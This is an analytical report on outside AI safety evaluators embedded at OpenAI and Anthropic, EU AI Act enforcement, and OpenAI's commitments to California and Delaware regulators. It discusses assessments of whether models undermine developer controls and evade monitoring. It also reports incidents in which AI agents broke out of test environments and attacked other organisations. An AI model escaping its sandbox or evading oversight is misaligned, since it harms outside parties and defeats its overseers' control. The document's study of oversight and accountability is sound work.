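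METR's job at OpenAI is much narrower than its job at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine samples of the model's versions, outputs and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, without settling its scope.

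Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results affect release decisions. That information could be especially useful because a company can run a good test and then ignore the result.

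Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse the internal workings of models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day buy its assessor could reward favourable assessments with an acquisition offer.

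### Apollo's assessment step by step

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of the four. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is roughly 500 working days in total if they work full time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent at most 18 working days on site in total.

The six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will assess four claims about its models: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The agreement limits the researchers to these claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Within those limits, Apollo can see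 code, training data and reinforcement learning results, and send its own questions to unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material might look bad.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

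Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitoring system was switched off for a week while staff were using a new model. Apollo can talk to the engineer if they are on the approved list, but it can publish information from the conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring records, if they fall within the agreed period. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

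The attestation rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a story that would embarrass it. Requiring some confirmation is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor who prints a rumour could damage a company unfairly. But Apollo could have checked the story with a second employee instead, as a journalist would. Under the rule, an engineer who is not on the list would have to let OpenAI know about the conversation before it had properly started, and few people will report their employer's failings under those conditions.

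Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each must describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. If the evidence for a conclusion is redacted, readers could have to take Apollo's word that it supports the conclusion.

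The table compares the original pledge with the two sets of terms.

| | Amodei's September pledge | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Access like an employee's, on a continuing basis | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records, for four months |
| Staff | Direct access | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
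| Publication | No editorial control by the company | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain and a confirmation rule for what staff say |

### Conflicts of interest and work for rivals

Few organisations have the skills to assess a frontier model, so the same ones tend to work for several developers. METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins and disclose conflicts of interest.

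Disclosure would tell readers about a conflict of interest without removing it. The ban on simultaneous work for more than one developer, which the companies discussed in October, would protect trade secrets but could leave an evaluator dependent on one developer for most of its work. A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from taking jobs at a company they had assessed. This would address the risk that they write favorable reports in the hope of being hired, but it would be hard on small nonprofits, whose staff might earn far more at the companies they assess.

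### Who could enforce these terms

Under each agreement, the company and the evaluator owe each other duties. Apollo's duties to OpenAI include protecting confidential information, keeping to the approved list of employees and following the attestation rule. OpenAI's duties to Apollo include providing the agreed access and not using redactions or claims of secrecy to hide bad news. Anthropic likewise has a duty to respect METR's right to publish, and METR's team has signed binding agreements in return.

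If OpenAI suppressed a finding because it was unfavourable, Apollo could claim a breach, assuming the agreement is binding on this point. Damages would probably be small because Apollo would have lost little money, so a court order allowing publication would be more useful. Apollo would also have to consider how suing might affect its future work, since OpenAI decides whether the pilot leads to a longer arrangement and other developers would be watching. It would be more likely to publish its report with a complaint about the missing finding, which its terms seem to allow. METR could similarly question a redaction by Anthropic in public. Public objections are probably the most practical remedy under either agreement, and they are much cheaper for an evaluator than a lawsuit.

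An outsider would find the agreement much harder to enforce. A ChatGPT customer could argue that it was meant to benefit the public, citing OpenAI's statement, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessments would give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks. But the claim would probably fail the last part of California's test for third-party beneficiaries, because it is hard to believe that OpenAI expected to give millions of users a right to sue over its redactions.

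The FTC or a state attorney general could rely on the companies' public statements instead. If OpenAI hid a finding because it was unfavourable, after announcing that it would not do so, the announcement might count as deceptive, provided it mattered to consumers. Altman's promise in September would be a weaker basis for a case, because OpenAI could reply that the November agreements are a first phase and that Altman gave no deadline for the rest. Regulators can also demand the evidence behind a redaction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over what he called a "loss of control", could seek that evidence through the court.

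A company that pledges to give outside evaluators employee-like access could make the pledge much easier to enforce by writing it into its safety policy. Under SB 53, California's attorney general would then have a specific commitment to enforce, at least until the company amended the policy.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in a story by the US broadcaster NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators learn what they have missed.

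Assessors' lack of access to messages is a serious gap. The New York Times's account of how OpenAI executives asked for faster testing before the Hugging Face incident relied on company emails. An assessor who can see training data but not messages could establish that a model misbehaved without learning that somebody had warned about it.

Mowshowitz noted that none of the four assessments covers the first job in Amodei's plan, checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important objection for anyone interested in enforcing promises. Apollo might show that OpenAI's monitoring works well without establishing whether OpenAI ran every test its safety policy requires. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and let them in voluntarily. Nathan Calvin, another critic he quotes, thought they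 were a reasonable first step.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers were more hostile, and thought the agreements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to hide. OpenAI had fired them a few weeks earlier for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni later wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

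The three dismissed employees have a grievance against the company. Their dismissal does not show that Apollo's terms are bad, but it may affect how those terms work. Balesni reported that his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders, and an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decline to talk to Apollo even with permission.

OpenAI said its protocols balanced deep access against security and confidentiality, and that it had drawn them up with input from the assessors. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting access to some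 of its most sensitive tools and models.

Security is a good reason to keep the most sensitive files on secure machines, because someone who copied an unreleased model or the code used to train it could do great harm, and every additional person with access adds to the risk. It is a weaker reason for a company to choose which employees an assessor may interview, particularly since METR's team works under looser rules at Anthropic, which has much the same secrets to protect.

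OpenAI also linked the assessments to the White House accord, which requires it to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The accord does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI may well satisfy it with agreements that do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so they have the same deadline for an external auditor. Elon Musk of xAI responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", which endorsed the plan without committing xAI to any part of it. When the accord appeared, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies already expanding their work with outside evaluators.

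Earlier in the year, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its first report on risks across the industry, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). xAI was not among them. Each participant also gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

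That exercise covered two companies that did not join the September pledges and examined models in internal use, which many other assessments leave out. It also gave the companies more control over publication than Anthropic later kept over METR's embedded team. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so Google and Meta could build on it to meet the accord's deadline without embedding outside evaluators.

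### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how much such an arrangement can distort an audit. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

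Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). From a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

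Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. The false readings often clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' emissions vary), and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters.

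The changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of taking away a company's power to choose its auditor. Some of the improvement probably came from the repeated measurements, since an auditor who expects to be checked has a reason to be honest no matter who pays. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that exceeded the limits, whereas an evaluator's report on an AI company may have no legal consequences.

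AI evaluators also differ from the Gujarat auditors in what they stand to lose. They are mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC, and a nonprofit with other funders does not need a developer's fee the way a small engineering firm does. But it does need access to models to do its work, and an evaluator that annoys OpenAI could lose that access. This risk could influence a report even if the developer pays nothing.

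AI evaluations would also be harder to repeat than chimney measurements, where a second technician can use a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less dependable as an evaluation moves from a single model to several interacting agents. Two teams could honestly reach different conclusions about OpenAI's monitoring. A second team could still check simpler facts, such as whether a company ran a promised test on the date it gave.

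A government could try a version of the Gujarat system by charging developers a fee, using the money to pay evaluators, and assigning the evaluators itself. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, but developers would still lose the power to pick a lenient evaluator if a public body chose for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation should require embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop developers from refusing to have evaluators, but it would do much less for the evaluators' independence if developers still chose them.

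### Grading how much an audit can establish

An honest evaluator with poor access may still give false assurance, so some researchers want audits to include a grade for how thoroughly the auditor could check the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four such grades, called AI Assurance Levels. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

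The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which might be necessary if rival governments wanted to verify an agreement on AI. Brundage and colleagues treated the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not expect companies to reach the highest level soon, partly because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

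Apollo's four months at OpenAI would probably fall towards the lower end of this scale, because the agreement limits the claims, the models and the period. METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger, since its team has broader access and can report on the company's practices as well as its models. SecureBio's review of one chapter would rank below both. Companies can now describe all three as work by independent evaluators, and a school district comparing two chatbots would have to read the terms closely to tell them apart. A published grade would save the district some of that work, provided someone other than the company assigned it.

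## The EU Code of Practice and the companies that did not fully sign

The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable AI models through its AI Act and offers companies a voluntary code as one way to show that they comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published this General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Most leading US developers signed it, but Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters. Both have the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed in full.

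In the US, the Student Privacy Pledge preceded most of the state laws that replaced it, and the White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until Congress legislated. The EU already has a law, the AI Act, which companies must obey even if they decline to sign the Code.

### The duties in the Act and the three chapters

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for businesses that build products with it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

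Because the most advanced models present what the Act calls systemic risk, their providers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. According to PPC Land, these extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model presents systemic risk.

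Independent experts drafted the Code in three chapters.

| Chapter | Which providers it concerns | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All | A standard form for documenting a model |
| Copyright | All | Practical steps for the copyright policy the Act requires |
| Safety and Security | The few with the most advanced models | Methods for assessing and managing systemic risk |

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. If a signatory skipped one of the Code's measures, the Commission would therefore still have to show that the company had breached the Act. But the company would lose its easiest way of proving that it complied with the Act.

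The safety chapter also covers how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the chapter's commitments, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must describe who does what in its written safety framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The White House accord divides responsibility similarly but does not require signatories to set out the division in a document that a regulator can demand.

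### What the safety chapter requires of outside evaluators

Signatories to the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside testing only if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through this process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

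The company gives a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report should include the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality and security allow, or explain why there was no outside evaluation. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, so they can look for dangers the earlier tests missed.

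These rules are firmer than those in the White House accord, which do not define the auditor's tests. But the company still chooses its evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The evaluators examine the model but have no general right to check whether the company keeps its other promises, so METR's team at Anthropic has a broader job than the Code requires.

It is debatable whether a company that has not signed must use outside evaluators. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation, including tests that try to make the model misbehave, but does not mention outside evaluators.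 An introductory passage accepts either internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A non-signatory could therefore argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough, though Virkkunen's remarks suggest that the Commission would be hard to persuade.

### What signing is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory that follows the Code has a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than a company that proves compliance by other means.

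Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A non-signatory has to show that it meets its duties through other adequate means and tell the AI Office what those means are. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

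A developer that has not signed the Code can use its own method to test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would probably have to explain to the AI Office why that method works as well as the Code's. A signatory would mainly have to show that it had properly applied a method the Commission has already accepted.

Because of the gap analysis, a company that rejects the Code may still have to measure itself against it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

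Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they hear how the office interprets the Code and can respond. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the office discussed clauses on "marginal risk", which let a company judge its model by how much danger it adds to what already exists. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This could matter to a developer that wants to relax its safeguards because its competitors have weaker ones. The office published a report on the meeting about two weeks later, so Meta could read the same guidance, but it could not take part in the discussion.

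### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. Four were the large US technology companies Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs had also signed. The other eleven were ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately because it had signed only the safety chapter. The reason for the drop in the total is unclear, but every leading US or European developer that Kroet named as an early signatory was still on the list.

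Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance have not signed the Code, nor has any other large Chinese developer. Zhipu is perhaps the most notable absence, because it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Act applies to a Chinese company that puts a model on the EU market just as it does to an American one, so these companies also need another way to show that they comply.

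### Why Meta refused

Meta announced in July 2025, about a week after the Code appeared, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. A group of large European companies had asked the Commission to delay the Act, and Kaplan said he shared their concern that the rules would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe and the businesses that want to build on it.

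The Code's own text contradicts the claim that it exceeds the Act. Paul, Weiss quotes a passage describing the Code as guidance to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". If a measure does go further than the law, a company that has not signed can refuse to follow it and defend its own approach.

Kaplan's argument is stronger for the commitment to use outside evaluators than for the documentation form. The commitment is more specific than anything in Article 55, so Meta could reasonably say that signing would take away a choice the Act leaves open. The form mostly gives companies a convenient way to record information they have to keep anyway.

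His point about legal uncertainty is harder to accept. The Act's duties are broad, and a developer that signs at least knows which measures the Commission considers sufficient. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up some of that certainty for more freedom to decide how to comply. This may be sensible for a company with a large legal department, but a start-up would probably find it expensive to design and defend its own methods.

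In August 2026 Meta accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). The Commission's first list of signatories to that code included more than 180 organisations. Like the general-purpose Code, it helps companies meet duties that bind them whether or not they sign. Meta's acceptance suggests that it objected to the contents of the general-purpose Code, or perhaps to their cost, more than to codes of this kind.

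### Why xAI signed one chapter

At the end of July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would do great harm to innovation.

The Commission replied that xAI must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties "via alternative adequate means". xAI can therefore rely on the Code when the AI Office asks how it assesses the risk of a cyberattack, but needs its own explanation when the office asks how it respects copyright. Its competitor Mistral can rely on the Code for both.

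xAI signed only the safety chapter, which let it support safety measures without endorsing copyright rules that could restrict its training data. The Act still requires xAI to have a copyright policy and summarize its training content, so leaving out the copyright chapter may have little practical benefit. It also doesn't affect xAI's exposure under other EU laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images connected with xAI's Grok chatbot appeared there.

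### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after they took effect, because its powers began only on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

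The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. One set of questions was about safety. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The answers could reveal the same kind of restrictions that critics found in OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators.

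The other set of requests was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for failing to answer. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

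The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received binding requests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This is a sign that the Commission intends to apply the Act to Chinese developers, none of which had signed the Code. It will be harder to tell whether the Commission can compel a company with little business in Europe to answer.

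People outside the AI Office can also report problems to it. A business that builds a product on a general-purpose model has the right under the Act to complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. If a company made a reading app with Meta's model and Meta refused to supply the documentation the Act requires, the app maker could complain even though Meta never signed the transparency chapter. The complaint could lead the office to investigate. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about failures that customers cannot see.

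### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

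By 4 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies, although news outlets had described it as "investigating" them since October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that day, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

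Any such case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If the exemption applies, the Commission might have no power to act on some of the most dangerous things a model has done so far.

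The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the model that escaped was one the company already sold in the EU, or a version of it, and weakest if it was an experimental model the company had never released.

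Politics may also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both of the likely defendants are American. Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In November three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to support full enforcement, including fining companies and removing models from the market where necessary. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and wanted the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. This weakness affects signatories and non-signatories, since signing the Code does not make a company's reports more accurate.

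### How non-signatories have fared

There is little evidence so far that the Commission treats non-signatories more harshly. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies closest to formal proceedings, both signed the whole Code. The attacks by their agents are a much better explanation for this than their signatures. No public record shows a formal step against Meta under these rules, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

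Signing may also affect how a company is treated in less visible ways. Virkkunen said that the Commission did not send its August questions to every provider because it already had a close dialogue with some of them. Signatories meet the AI Office regularly in the taskforce, so they have more chances to answer its questions informally. The companies that received the copyright requests had stayed out of informal talks, which non-signatories are probably more likely to do. But the stated reasons for those requests were the companies' silence and their missing summaries, and Meta could avoid both problems without signing the code.

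Meta's refusal has therefore brought it few disadvantages, as far as outsiders can tell. It must explain its own methods of compliance, may have to answer more questions, and cannot cite a signature to seek a smaller fine. In return, it keeps some freedom over how it complies. It still faces the same maximum fine as Google or OpenAI, and the Commission can demand its documents, test its models and restrict their sale in the EU. A company that declined the White House commitments had no comparable duty in their place.

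## OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not oppose its restructuring plan. The promises cover who controls the company, how its directors make safety decisions, and what it must tell the two states in advance. California's version also names the court that will settle any dispute. California sued OpenAI in that court in November 2026, but under consumer protection and nuisance law rather than for breach of the agreement.

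### Why OpenAI needed the two states

OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. This would also make a stock market listing possible.

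State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California, so it came under both states' supervision. In September 2025 the two attorneys general met OpenAI and wrote to its board that the restructuring plan "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. OpenAI could not decline this review the way a company can decline to sign a privacy pledge. Either attorney general could have challenged the plan in court, and even an unsuccessful suit might have delayed it while investors waited.

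The attorneys general had enough bargaining power to influence OpenAI's restructuring plan. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the final version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company but holds only about 26 per cent of it, as San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported.

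Outsiders had to work through the attorneys general. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

### The two documents and the 20 concessions

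OpenAI and the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a six-page *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated 27 October. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection after a review of more than a year. According to State AG Report, the statement's main commitments are that the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, the company puts public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, and Jennings gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

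Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", counts 20 concessions in the two documents. They match 20 of the California memorandum's numbered paragraphs, and the campaign cites an equivalent in Delaware's statement for 18. The other two are specific to California: OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the nonprofit's charitable assets in the state will serve their charitable purpose.

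The deal was less demanding than the number of concessions suggests, since several of them preserved OpenAI's existing practices. For example, OpenAI had already published the charter that the memorandum requires it to publish, and its safety committee could already halt the release of a model. But OpenAI can no longer drop these practices as freely as it could drop a voluntary commitment.

California's memorandum looks much more like a binding agreement than the federal testing memoranda do. It has two signatures, its duties are mostly definite, and Bonta agreed not to object in exchange for OpenAI's promises. One possible weakness is that it calls those promises "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact. OpenAI could argue that some paragraphs only described the structure it was planning. That argument would be hard to make about paragraphs that say what OpenAI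 "will" do in later years, and it is also weakened by the phrase "It is therefore agreed", which introduces the whole list.

According to its title, Delaware's document is a decision by Attorney General Jennings not to object. If OpenAI broke one of the commitments in it, Jennings would probably rely more on her powers over Delaware charities than on contract law.

### The main safety terms

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against its shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum requires OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to make an exception for safety and security. On these questions, directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". For example, if delaying a new model would reduce the risk of a cyberattack but cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, the directors must ignore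 the lost sales.

This rule applies to directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions about how to test a model. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. Through a contract between the nonprofit and the company, OpenAI must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This goes further than SB 53, which only holds a developer to the policy it wrote for itself.

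The committee's strongest explicit power is over releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could probably have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the danger.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, although the chair may attend the company's board meetings. Zico Kolter was the first chair under the new structure. The memorandum required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

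The table shows which terms have a deadline or a reporting duty.

| Subject | What OpenAI must do | Deadline or report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Make directors consider only the mission | None |
| Safety committee | Give it a contractual approval right | Send Bonta the contract promptly and warn him before materially changing the committee's authority |
| Separate directors | Have a second director who serves only the nonprofit | Within one year of the restructuring |
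| Progress towards the mission | Publish a report | At least once a year |
| Meetings with Bonta's office | Make board members and senior managers available | Twice a year for the nonprofit's mission committee, quarterly for the company's managers |
| Change of control, mission or the nonprofit's rights, or a move out of California | Give written notice before the nonprofit consents | At least 21 days |
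| Directors who serve on both boards | Train them in their duties to each | Every year |

For changes that require 21 days' notice, the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the required information, so an incomplete letter does not start the 21 days. Bonta may hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum does not let him veto the change, so he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

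The memorandum has no comparable rule for accidents. OpenAI must keep Bonta's office informed about its operations at the regular meetings, but no paragraph requires it to notify him when an agent escapes from a test.

### Remedies, and who can use them

The memorandum sets no penalty, fixed payment or cure period. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. An order would suit most of these terms better than damages, since the harm from a missing director or a late report would be hard to measure in money.

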